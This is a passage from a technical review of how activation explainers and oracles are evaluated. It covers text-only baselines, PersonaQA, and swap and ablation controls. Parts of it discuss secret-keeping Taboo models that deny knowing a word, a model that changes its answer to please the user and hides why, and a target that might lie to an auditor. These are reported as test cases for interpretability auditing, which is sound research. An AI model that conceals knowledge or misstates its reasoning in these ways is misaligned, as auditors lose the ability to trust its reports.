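| A star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average of the six | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only model ties with LIT on Llama and beats it on Ministral, mostly because of the constellation results. Patchscopes scores far lower on both, but its scores are unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama evaluation in sequence instead of on parallel processors, the Patchscopes average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. That increase is larger than all but two of the gaps between LIT and the text-only model in the table.

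Li and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the text-only baseline, which is true of the averages but not of every task. On Llama, LIT was significantly better at naming athletes' positions and sports, and on Ministral it was slightly but significantly better at positions. The averages also give 36 questions about food the same weight as 1,344 about positions. If every question counted equally, LIT would lead on Llama by about 0.71 to 0.66, and the baseline would still lead on Ministral by about 0.69 to 0.66.

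I would not read LIT's wins as a sign of privileged information, because the text-only model has the same knowledge as the target and can retrieve whatever the target retrieves about an athlete. A more mundane explanation is the 20-token limit. LIT's fine-tuning taught it to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gives the answer. Li and colleagues note elsewhere in their study that the limit penalises wordy models.

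### Recovering the text first, then answering from it

Equal scores show that the text is sufficient, but an explainer doesn't have the text. It could only use this route if the activations preserve the text well enough to reason from. Li and colleagues tested this in a second experiment:

1. They trained an "inverter", a model that takes activations from layer 15 of the target and writes out the text that produced them. The training data were 8.8 million passages from a reading-comprehension dataset.
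2. They ran the target on the fragments from the six tasks, which the inverter had never seen, and let the inverter reconstruct each fragment.
3. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to a model without access to any activations.
4. They compared its answers with the explainer's.

The next table gives the results for Llama when an ordinary chat model does the answering.

| The model has to name | LIT | Text recovered from all activations | Patchscopes | Text recovered from one activation |
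|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With the activations for all tokens, the reconstruction is almost perfect. It scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Given the recovered text, the answering model scores within 0.01 of its result with the original on every task. LIT keeps its lead on the two athlete tasks and is level or behind on the other four. Li and colleagues write that inversion always does better when the explainer is also limited to layer 15, but in their own figures LIT still leads on positions (0.68) and sports (0.83). An inverter for layer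 7 gave nearly the same results as the one for layer 15, so the finding isn't specific to layer 15.

A single activation preserves much less. The better of two inverters, built on an older model called T5, reached a BLEU score of only 13. Its reconstructions tend to keep the structure of the original text but get the details wrong. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The recovered text was still enough to match or beat Patchscopes on currencies, foods and companies. It fell well short on athletes and constellations, where the answer depends on the exact name in the fragment.

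Patchscopes also had an advantage in this comparison because it inserts each activation at every layer of the explainer in turn and is marked correct if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. When Li and colleagues scored only its output from one layer, it got between 0.06 and 0.16, and the recovered text did better on every task except constellations, where both were close to zero.

The experiment shows that text inversion is enough to achieve most of these explainers' performance on these tasks, but not that the explainers work this way. The inverter is a separate model that Li and colleagues trained for the purpose, and LIT might instead detect "dollar" directly, after the target has retrieved it. Scores on these questions can't distinguish the two methods, because both produce the same answer.

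Comparing an explainer with a model that sees only the text requires cases in which the text stays the same but the right answer changes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies an autoencoder's explainer, trained only on activations from the original model, to Taboo models with different secret words. Three of these models processed exactly the same text, and the explanations gave three different answers. An explainer that only recovered the text would have had the same text to work from each time.

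Other researchers turned the two-stage experiment into a method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026). An inverter reconstructs the source text from an activation without knowing the question, so the question's wording can't influence the reconstruction. A separate frozen model then answers from the reconstruction alone. Anyone can compare the reconstruction with the original text to see where an error came in. But a method that aims to reproduce the source text has no obvious way to capture anything the target added to it. If it worked perfectly on the example of Alice and her suitcase, it would return only the sentence about the suitcase.

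### Oracles that restated nearby words

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the published oracles for Qwen3 on questions closer to an auditor's than "What is the currency of New Zealand?", which can be answered without an explainer. They had a particular reason to worry about text inversion, because in Karvonen and colleagues' recipe, most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the tokens around an activation.

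Many of the oracles' answers were too vague to be wrong. Claude Opus, acting as judge, rated about half of the responses in one set of 77 as vague or generic. When the oracles gave specifics, these were often fabricated. In one case the target was calculating the number of ways to arrange some plates, and the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA". Much like the reconstructions from a single activation, that answer matched the kind of problem but not its content.

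The most revealing experiment tested whether an oracle could explain backtracking, where a reasoning model writes "Wait" and revises what it has just done. The researchers gave the oracle the model's activations over a few tokens at that point and asked why the model was about to revise its work. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text left about 5%, or roughly 100 out of 2,300.

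They then rewrote the earlier reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason, while keeping the probed tokens the same. In one example, the target originally checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the rewrite had it check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the probed tokens. Across 15 rewritten cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the probed text. The oracle never saw those keywords as text, so it was using the activations, but it was recovering the keywords from them.

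Jakkli and colleagues also designed three tasks on which nearby text can't help, and the oracles were at or near chance on all three:

- The target had to answer an arithmetic problem immediately, and the oracle had to predict the answer. It kept saying 10 or 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.
- The target read a problem either in full or with a key fact missing. The researchers picked phrases that occur in both versions of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether anything was missing. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.
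- The target changed its answer to please the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish this reasoning from reasoning the user hadn't influenced. Given the whole response, it reached an AUC of only 0.60.

These results count against the released oracles, although the activations may not have contained all of the answers. On the third task, a probe reached an AUC of 0.77, which suggests that the activations contained some signal. However, the researchers tested the probe on its own training data, so its AUC on new data would probably be lower.

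Bauer and colleagues dispute the third result. They found that oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" regardless of the question, which lowers accuracy to chance even when the oracle gives "Yes" a higher probability in the cases where it is correct. On their own test of this kind, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This bias is a good reason to distrust accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but it can't fully explain the earlier result, because the 0.60 was already an AUC. The 0.60 came from only 20 prompts, so the disagreement may be partly noise.

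The oracles did beat the text-only model in one setting. Jakkli and colleagues steered the target's activations towards talking like a pirate, but so slightly that its output barely changed. The oracle detected the shift, while a language model that read only the output did not, because the text contained very little evidence of it.

### Making the comparison fair

A weak text-only baseline makes the explainer look better than it is, and a badly chosen strong one can hide a real effect. The cleanest comparison gives the baseline text instead of activations and keeps everything else the same.

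The text-only model should therefore start from the same weights as the explainer. If the explainer is a copy of the target, the text-only model will also have Alice's biography in its weights. This is fair, because the explainer could have used the same knowledge. However, a copy of the target that reads the same text also computes the same activations on its way to an answer. If the two models tie, the answer may still be in those activations, but the tie shows that it can be obtained without extracting them.

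The baseline should also get the same training as the explainer, with text in place of activations. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective as their oracle but gave it all the text up to the probed point. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they don't regard this as strong evidence because they ran the comparison only at that early stage. If the text-only model matched the oracle on every task, they argue, the oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains something, or help to audit a different model, but the oracle would be no more useful than the text for monitoring.

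Extra training can also lower the baseline's score. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, one answering model was a Llama fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions with text instead of activations. Given the text recovered from all activations, it named the right sport for 39% of athletes, compared with 76% for the ordinary chat model. Benchmark builders should run both versions and compare the explainer with whichever scores higher.

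The result can depend on how much of the text the baseline sees. An activation late in a text may contain information from everything before it, so the baseline needs all of that text. In the backtracking study, the probed tokens were short strings like ". Wait,", which contain little information, and a language model that saw only those tokens got none of 181 questions right. With the user's prompt added, it got 51 right. The oracle beat both baselines, but its activations contained information from the reasoning between the prompt and the probed tokens, which neither baseline saw.

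Both models should have the same limit on answer length and the same number of attempts. If Patchscopes gets 32 outputs per question, the baseline should too. The wording of the question also affects the results. When Li and colleagues asked LIT for the "official currency" in the New Zealand example, it named the fifty-cent coin, but when they asked for the "monetary unit", it correctly named the New Zealand dollar. Rewordings like this, which kept the meaning, lowered LIT's average by 0.044, and on the food task one of them cut performance by as much as 60%. A benchmark that tries several wordings for the explainer but uses the first draft for the baseline therefore favors the explainer.

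The comparison can also be unfair to the explainer, because a text-only model that reads a whole passage has an obvious advantage over an oracle that gets one activation. Bauer and colleagues found that, on their own backtracking task, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched the text-only baseline at about 20 activations and beat it at 50. A test with only one activation would have made the oracle look much worse than the baseline.

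A second baseline uses a stronger, outside model and tests something different. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used both baselines in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder on Qwen3 8B and tested whether its explanations reveal a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essayist's native language. They removed documents that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen about each attribute in 32 different wordings, giving it either the document or explanations of activations from four to eight random places in the document.

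For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the document. Bazzani and Mossing infer that Qwen uses information about authors to predict text but can't or won't state that information when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the explanations. The explanations may well tell us something about Qwen, but an auditor who wants to know about the author and has access to Opus would do better to show it the document.

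Even the comparison within Qwen isn't quite fair. The autoencoder's training began with descriptions of texts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, which may have trained the explainer to mention things that Qwen wouldn't otherwise look for. Qwen also received eight explanations for each place in the document. A fairer control would be a copy of Qwen trained to write the same descriptions from the text, with the same number of samples. If the explanations from activations still did better, the evidence for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

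### When the text would have been enough

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked the training of their autoencoders with five tests, one of which checked whether the explanations reveal a user's occupation when the context implies it. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore don't measure whether autoencoders are uniquely useful, and the researchers use them only to compare autoencoders with each other.

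The same caution applies to an autoencoder's reconstruction score. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its explanations copied more of the input, quoting an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It explained 64% of the variance in the activations, while the full autoencoder explained about 80%. So an explanation can get most of the score by quoting a short passage. In their other evaluations, they saw no sign that the copying had done much harm so far.

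Still, an explanation can be worth having even when the text contains the answer, because a reader with the whole text may work out things that the target never did. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the target suspected a test while it was writing a reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with showing the target the transcript and asking whether it comes from an evaluation. The target can now combine clues from across the conversation that it hadn't combined at the time, and it might lie. An explainer that receives a single activation has much less material to draw new conclusions from, and its training rewards it for describing that activation, whether or not the target would have been honest. On this view, restricting the explainer to one activation is useful, and a text-only model's high score is irrelevant because it reflects what can be inferred from the transcript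 rather than what the target had noticed.

I find this argument persuasive for a narrow bottleneck, but many explainers don't have one. LIT, for example, receives enough activations for an inverter to reproduce the input almost word for word. An explainer with that much information can draw new conclusions nearly as freely as a reader of the transcript. Even a single activation held enough text to match Patchscopes on three of the six tasks. The changes that make oracles more accurate also widen the bottleneck. The 50 activations that put Bauer and colleagues' oracle ahead of its baseline also gave it more text to reason from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves present the benefit of the bottleneck as speculation.

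Explanations might also help a reader who has no time for the full text. Current autoencoders are poorly suited to this because they write up to 500 tokens about each activation, so explaining every token of a transcript produces far more to read than the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining every token impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose a few positions and may miss the important ones. To test whether reading the selected explanations saves any effort, researchers should compare them with a summary of the same length, written by an ordinary language model that has read the whole transcript.

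## Separating the target's knowledge from the explainer's

If every model involved has learned the same facts, a text-only baseline can't show which model's knowledge an explanation contains. Researchers can solve this by teaching a fact to only one of the models. Suppose Alice's biography mentions Norway, and only the target has learned its contents. If the explainer outputs "Norway", it either got this from the target or guessed. If only the explainer has learned the biography and it still outputs "Norway", it is presenting its own knowledge as the target's.

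| | Explainer hasn't learned the fact | Explainer has learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Target has learned it | Right answers come from the target or from guessing | Right answers could come from either model |
| Target hasn't learned it | Right answers are guesses | Right answers come from the explainer or from guessing |

A benchmark should include all four combinations of whether the target and the explainer have learned the fact. The case where neither has learned it is easy to leave out, but it measures how often guessing succeeds, and the other scores are hard to interpret without that baseline.

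### PersonaQA and its two harder versions

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated profiles of 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude and GPT-4o then generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. The researchers fine-tuned a target model on these texts but did not fine-tune the explainers on them. They then ran the target on sentences like "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and had an explainer complete phrases such as "The country of origin for".

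The three versions differ in how easy the answers are to guess. In the original, the attributes fit the name. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version keeps the names but assigns the attributes at random, so a guess based on the name is usually wrong, though an explainer can still score some points by naming common sports or games. The fantasy version uses invented names and attributes, which rules out both kinds of guess.

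These are the results on the country question, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target:

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's 0.72 is twice the text-only score, which would look like good evidence without the other two versions. The gap is even larger on Ministral, where LIT named the right country for every person in the original version and the text-only model scored 0.03, mostly because it refused or chatted past the 20-token limit. But LIT scored only 0.01 on the shuffled version, so its perfect score came almost entirely from guessing countries that fit the names.

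An appendix shows that LIT usually gave the original answers about countries instead of the shuffled ones. With Llama activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, LIT scored 0.03 when the researchers marked its answers against those facts and 0.94 when they marked them against the original ones. For example, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but LIT still answered Pakistan.

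Li and colleagues conclude that the explainer was relying on its own knowledge. That is plausible, but the target also began as a Llama model and presumably associated the name with Pakistan before fine-tuning, so its activations may still have contained that association. The result shows that LIT didn't report what the target had learned in fine-tuning, but not whether "Pakistan" came from the explainer or from the target's older associations.

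Patchscopes did better than LIT on two of the shuffled questions, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. But it gets 32 attempts at each question, and a few popular answers are correct for many people. An ordinary Llama given 32 attempts but no activations scored 0.19 on both, so most of the Patchscopes score can be achieved without reading activations.

### What the zeros leave open

The fantasy scores of zero are a weaker result than they look, because the activations may not have contained the facts being tested. The target completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with 86% accuracy on countries and 50% on board games, while an untrained Llama scored zero. This shows that the target's weights store many of the facts, and that it can retrieve a country when the prompt is about countries. But the prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does little to trigger retrieval of a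 favorite board game, so the activations may not contain one.

In the fantasy version, the explainer also had to produce words like "Veloria" that it had never seen. Even if it detected that a person came from a particular country, it might not have been able to name that country. The fantasy version therefore tests both whether the explainer can detect the information and whether it can produce an unfamiliar name. The shuffled version is better in this respect because its answers are all ordinary words.

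### Teaching the explainer

Li and colleagues then taught explainers about the fantasy world. They made a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and trained the target on all 200. They trained the explainer on the biographies of 160 people before its usual LIT training, and tested it on the other 40. The explainer's training data therefore covered the sports and foods that exist in this world, but included nothing about the people in the test.

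For the reverse test, they kept this explainer and replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had never read about any of these people. The prompts contained names that only the explainer knew.

| Attribute | LIT, target has learned the facts | Probe, target has learned the facts | LIT, target has not learned the facts | Target's own recall | Explainer's own recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
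| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The last two columns show how well each model filled in the blanks about people it had trained on. The explainer's figures date from before its LIT training.

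The researchers think LIT's accuracy depends more on shared knowledge than on reading the activations, because it rose from zero once LIT had learned about the fantasy world. They also take the scores in the reverse test as evidence that LIT reports its own knowledge, since a faithful explainer should score zero when the target lacks the relevant knowledge.

Both conclusions ignore the guessing rate. With ten equally common answers, a blind guess is right 10% of the time. If some answers are more common and the explainer favors those, its guesses are right more often. The score of an explainer that had learned only the list of possible answers would also have risen above zero. With 40 people in the test, a score of 0.20 means eight right answers, compared with about four from blind guessing.

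The Patchscopes scores, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 across the two tests, are even harder to interpret. If its 32 outputs were independent guesses among ten answers, at least one would be right with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$$

Its outputs are certainly not independent, but they could reach 0.50 without containing any information about the person.

The reverse test also doesn't clearly show that the explainer looked people up in its own memory. The explainer could complete 97% of the sentences about sports, so it should have scored close to that if it had recovered each name from the activations and then recalled the person, but it scored 0.26. The later LIT training may have damaged its memory, or it may have failed to recover unfamiliar names. Guessing from the list would also explain most of these scores, though perhaps not the 0.45 on food.

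The reverse test does show that the explainer answers even when the target doesn't know the facts. The ordinary Llama had learned nothing about what these people like to eat, but the explainer still named their favorite foods. LIT's average accuracy was 0.27 with this target and 0.24 with the target that had learned the facts, so an auditor couldn't use accuracy to tell the two targets apart.

The low scores with the informed target don't prove that LIT overlooked something, because the probe did no better. It read the activation over the last token of the name at layer 15 and averaged 0.25. The target may not have retrieved the attributes by that point, or the probe may have been too weak to find them, since it had only 160 training examples for activations of 4,096 numbers and its fitting stopped after five iterations. On countries, the target could recall only 20% of the answers, so there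 was little to find.

Another appendix comes closer to the design with four combinations. The researchers had Patchscopes describe people from the shuffled set. Its accuracy was about 2% to 3% when neither model had learned the facts, and no better when only the target had. When both had learned them, it was between 19% and 35%, depending on the layer. This is good evidence that the method needs an explainer that has learned the facts. But the published table omits the case where only the explainer had learned them, so it can't show whether the target contributes anything.

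In one appendix experiment, the explanations did convey some of the target's knowledge. The prompt listed someone's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". Patchscopes used an explainer that had learned the same names with different attributes. It got part of the name right 14% of the time from the target's last layers, but never the full name. The target was about to write the first name, so its late activations already encoded that word, and the logit lens could have found it without an explainer.

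The PersonaQA results therefore support a narrower claim than Li and colleagues make. Questions with guessable answers can produce very high scores that don't depend on the target's fine-tuning, and explainers readily fill gaps with plausible answers. The experiments don't show that the activations contained facts the explainers missed, or that explainers in general can report only what they already know.

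### Oracles that reported facts they had never learned

The main evidence that explainers can report unfamiliar facts comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained their oracles only on the original models and then used them on fine-tuned versions.

The oracle researchers built their own copy of PersonaQA, with 100 people and shuffled attributes. On the open models, full training raised the oracle's accuracy from about 5% untrained to about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5 the oracle reached 35%, but simpler training recipes did about as well. LIT's six scores on the original researchers' shuffled set average 3.5%, but that set contains different people and the target models were different.

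These targets' ability to recall the facts depended on the question format. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of the yes-or-no versions, which is close to chance. For Llama and Qwen, the oracle answered the yes-or-no questions better than the target did, so it may have found information that the target had but couldn't use in that format.

A score of 14% could still come from guessing. An untrained oracle may score badly because it often fails to answer the question, while a trained one names a plausible food every time. Researchers could measure the trained oracle's guessing rate by running the same names through the original model, which has learned nothing about these people, and asking the same oracle the same questions.

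The Taboo test is more convincing, because the question doesn't reveal what kind of word to guess. It uses 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word, such as "gold" or "moon". The researchers prompted each target with "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and took activations from the prompt. They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals, which is based on the logit lens.

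Cywiński and colleagues, who created the secret-keeping models, had measured that 4%. The size of the gap depends on how much effort goes into each method. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. The choice of activations mattered even more. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with only the activation over the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That difference is as large as the gap between the full oracle and the earlier method. The oracle did recover secret words, but this sensitivity to setup is a reason not to rank methods by these numbers.

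Two related tests are less useful for separating sources of knowledge:

- In one, Gemma has learned to treat the user as male or female while denying that it knows. The text doesn't give the answer away, but an oracle that always guessed "male" would be right about every target trained that way.
- In the other, Llama 3.3 70B receives a secret instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internals-based method 52%. But the encoded instruction is in the prompt, and anyone can decode base64, so a good score could come from text inversion.

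The same team also used subtraction to remove the input's contribution. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations. When the fine-tuning data was risky financial advice, the oracle's descriptions pointed to finance. Subtraction largely cancels what both models represent about the prompt, so the finance topic is unlikely to have come from there.

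### Oracles that lost the word they were trained around

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on a model suspected of hiding something can make the oracle worse at finding the secret. An auditor might train it on that model expecting it to learn the model's peculiarities.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. "Cooperative" targets gave hints, while "strict" ones refused to help. They then trained an oracle for each target and one for the original model, all with the same questions and settings. The next table shows how often the oracles identified the secret word of cooperative targets fine-tuned only on Taboo data.

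| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A target with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A target with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on any secret-keeping target lowered its score, but training it on one with the same secret lowered the score much further. This effect was specific to the word. For example, when a target kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the oracle trained on a leaf target gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse. Strict targets were harder for every oracle and the differences were smaller, but training on the matching target still did not reliably help.

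The targets' activations evidently contained the word, since the original model's oracle usually found it there. Bersia and Gaintseva argue that it also survived inside the failing oracles. When the target had been asked for a hint, a probe on an oracle's own late activations identified which of the five secrets the target was keeping with about 93% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. Yet in the same setting, the logit lens ranked "leaf" 8,788th among possible words in the leaf oracle, compared with 3rd in the original model's oracle. Removing the fine-tuning from the oracle's layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than removing it elsewhere.

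The probe is the weakest part of this argument. It had only ten targets to tell apart, two for each word, and its training and test data included examples from the same targets, so it could have learned to recognise individual targets by other traces of their fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge this problem for their probes on the targets' activations, and it applies equally to the probes inside the oracles. The layer experiment doesn't depend on the probe, and it suggests that the fine-tuning in the middle layers suppresses the word.

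Why this happens is unclear, partly because the researchers describe the oracles in two ways. In one passage, each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of its target, so it may have inherited the habit of never saying "leaf". Elsewhere, every oracle starts from ordinary Qwen3 8B, and only the training activations differ. In that case, the oracle may have learned to ignore "leaf" because the activations contained a trace of the word throughout training, but the answers to the training questions were unrelated to it. Researchers could separate these explanations by training one oracle from the target's weights on ordinary activations, and another from ordinary weights on the target's activations.

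This result means that knowledge shared between the explainer and the target can make benchmark scores too high or too low. An explainer made from the target may name Alice's country without reading the activations, and it may also fail to report a secret that the activations contain. Its confidence is not a reliable guide to whether it is right, because the failing oracles often remained confident in a wrong word. An oracle trained on the original model avoids both problems, provided the auditor has access to that model.

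### Does a model explain itself better than another model would?

To test whether model A has privileged access to itself, some researchers train A and a second model, B, on the same questions about A with known answers, then test both on new questions about A. If A does better, it may have access to something about itself that the training examples don't contain. Repeating the training and testing with questions about B helps rule out the possibility that A is simply the more capable model.

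Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did this with questions about behavior, such as whether the model would choose a short-term or a long-term option. A model fine-tuned to predict its own behavior did so better than a different model trained on the first model's actual behavior. They describe this as evidence of introspection on simple tasks, but report that they couldn't elicit it on more complex ones. Li and colleagues cite the study as part of a literature with "mixed findings".

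That experiment doesn't transfer any activations between models. A model can predict its own choice by working out what it would choose, and its weights make it better at this than any other model. This is a form of access to itself, but it doesn't show that the model could describe an activation.

Belinda Li and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made a similar comparison for descriptions of internals, including what a model's features encode and how changes to its activations affect its output. Karvonen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models have privileged access to their own internals. Li and colleagues are more careful, writing that using a model to explain itself *generally* works better than using a different one, and that privileged access appears to account for *part* of the explainers' success on new questions.

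An advantage of this kind can also arise simply because different models store information in different formats. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral explainer on Llama's activations, it scored 0.00 on their currency questions, while a Llama explainer scored 0.79. On questions about athletes' sports, the scores were 0.20 and 0.84. A model that sees only the text answers these questions well, so the Llama explainer's advantage here can't be due to privileged information. The researchers add that their training may have been inadequate.

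A fairer comparison model would start from the same weights as the target but be fine-tuned differently, so that it could read the same format. The questions would have to be about how the target processes an input, not about facts that a copy of the target would also know.

### Same text, different targets

Siblings also allow a more direct test. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the explainer would give different answers, and checking whether the target's activations change what the explainer says. Using several sibling targets makes this a strong control. Suppose one target has learned that Alice is from Norway, a second that she is from Chile and a third that she is from Kenya. All three read "Alice is packing her suitcase", and one explainer, trained only on their common ancestor, answers the same question about each target's activations. The text, the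 question and the explainer's knowledge are the same each time, so they couldn't explain answers that match what each target learned.

The score should compare answers about the right target with answers about the wrong one. With $n$ targets, let $a_i$ be the answer that target $i$ has learned, and let $P(a_i \mid h_j)$ be how often the explainer gives that answer when it receives activations from target $j$. Then

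$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} P(a_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} P(a_i \mid h_j)$$

An explainer that answers "Norway" every time is right about one target in three, but its specificity is zero.

The PersonaQA results can be scored this way because the original and shuffled targets receive the same names. LIT gave the original target's countries 72% of the time and the shuffled target's 3% of the time, an average of 0.375. With the activations exchanged, it gave the shuffled countries for the original target 3% of the time and the original countries for the shuffled target 94% of the time, an average of 0.485. Its specificity, the first average minus the second, is therefore about −0.11. Under this score, the 72% no longer counts in LIT's favor, and the calculation requires neither a text-only baseline nor an estimate of the guessing rate.

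If the explainer receives activations from the targets' replies, those replies must also be the same across targets. Cooperative Taboo targets give hints, so an explainer could recover a hint about something that grows on trees and guess "leaf." In one condition, Bersia and Gaintseva therefore made every target give the same neutral replies, such as "I understand." The original model's oracle still did well on the cooperative targets, even though it could not have found the words in the replies.

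Before scoring any explainer, the builders should check that each target retrieves its fact on the test prompt. They can do this by training a probe on some targets and testing it on others, so that it can't succeed by recognising individual models. If the probe fails, they can choose a prompt that makes the target use the fact, such as one in which Alice is about to name her home town. The answers should also be words the explainer can already use, so that it doesn't fail only because it lacks the right word.

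## Removing, swapping and changing the activations

Comparing sibling targets requires several fine-tuned models, but other tests need only one target. The researcher keeps the question and the explainer the same, changes the activation, and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose an explainer answers "Norway" when it receives the activation over "Alice" in "Alice is packing her suitcase". The table shows what it would mean if the explainer still answered "Norway" after each of six changes.

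| What the explainer receives instead | What it means if the answer is still "Norway" |
|---|---|
| No activation | The question or the explainer's own knowledge is enough |
| Zeros, an average activation or a random vector | The same, even with something in the activation's place |
| The activation from an unrelated sentence | The same, even with a real activation in its place |
| The activation from "Pablo is packing his suitcase", where Pablo is from Chile | The explainer picks up the kind of sentence but not the person |
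| The original activation without its "Norway" direction | The rest of the activation still gives the answer away, or the direction was the wrong one |
| An activation from another layer or word | The information is widespread, or the explainer is guessing |

### Blank, average and random activations

Researchers can run an explainer without an activation by deleting the placeholder from its prompt or leaving the placeholder's ordinary vector in place. The resulting score estimates how well the explainer can answer from the question and its own knowledge alone. This estimate can be too low, because an explainer that always received activations in training may refuse or ramble without one, which makes the real activation look more informative than it is. A fairer control is a second explainer trained on the same questions without activations, so that it learns to guess as well as it can.

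A vector of zeros keeps the prompt's format intact, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and need not be neutral. For activation oracles, this control isn't well defined, because the oracle's formula divides each vector by its length, and a zero vector's length is zero. If the code avoids the division by adding nothing, the control is the same as giving no activation.

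The average activation is closer to what the explainer normally receives, but it still contains whatever the averaged inputs share. If a benchmark's prompts all describe someone packing a suitcase, their average may encode that scenario, and perhaps the most common country. Averaging over general text instead removes those clues. The benchmark average is better for testing whether the explainer extracts information specific to one prompt, while the general-text average is better for testing whether it extracts any information at all.

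Replacing an activation with a random vector tests whether any vector would work as well as the real one. If the explainer is sensitive to a vector's length, as LIT may be, the random vector should be as long as the activation it replaces. Even then, the random vector can itself reduce accuracy. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) inserted activations from one model into another. Without any insertion, the receiving model answered 8.8% of 396 questions correctly. Inserting random vectors of normal length reduced this to zero. If random vectors had been the only control, a method that added no information but did no damage would have appeared to raise accuracy by 8.8 percentage points.

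In the same study, the researchers checked their code by putting the receiving model's own activations back through the insertion procedure. The score stayed at exactly 8.8%, so the procedure itself did no harm.

### Activations from another input

Researchers can avoid artificial vectors by swapping in the activation from an unrelated input. They can do this across a benchmark by shuffling its activations, keeping the layer and the type of position the same. An explainer that always outputs "male" will score the same before and after the shuffle. But an explainer's score can drop sharply even if it detects only the broad topic. For example, if Alice's activation is replaced with one from a recipe, an explainer that can only distinguish travel from cooking will stop outputting "Norway".

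Researchers should also check the explainer's output after a swap. An explainer that reads Pablo's activation should output "Chile", but one disrupted by the swap might output anything. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows why in an experiment on a model's own predictions. Replacing the activations over the second mention of a name with activations from another prompt changed the gap between the model's scores for two answers by −4.123, while random vectors of the same length changed it by −4.126. The other prompt's content made almost no difference, so the effect came from the disruption.

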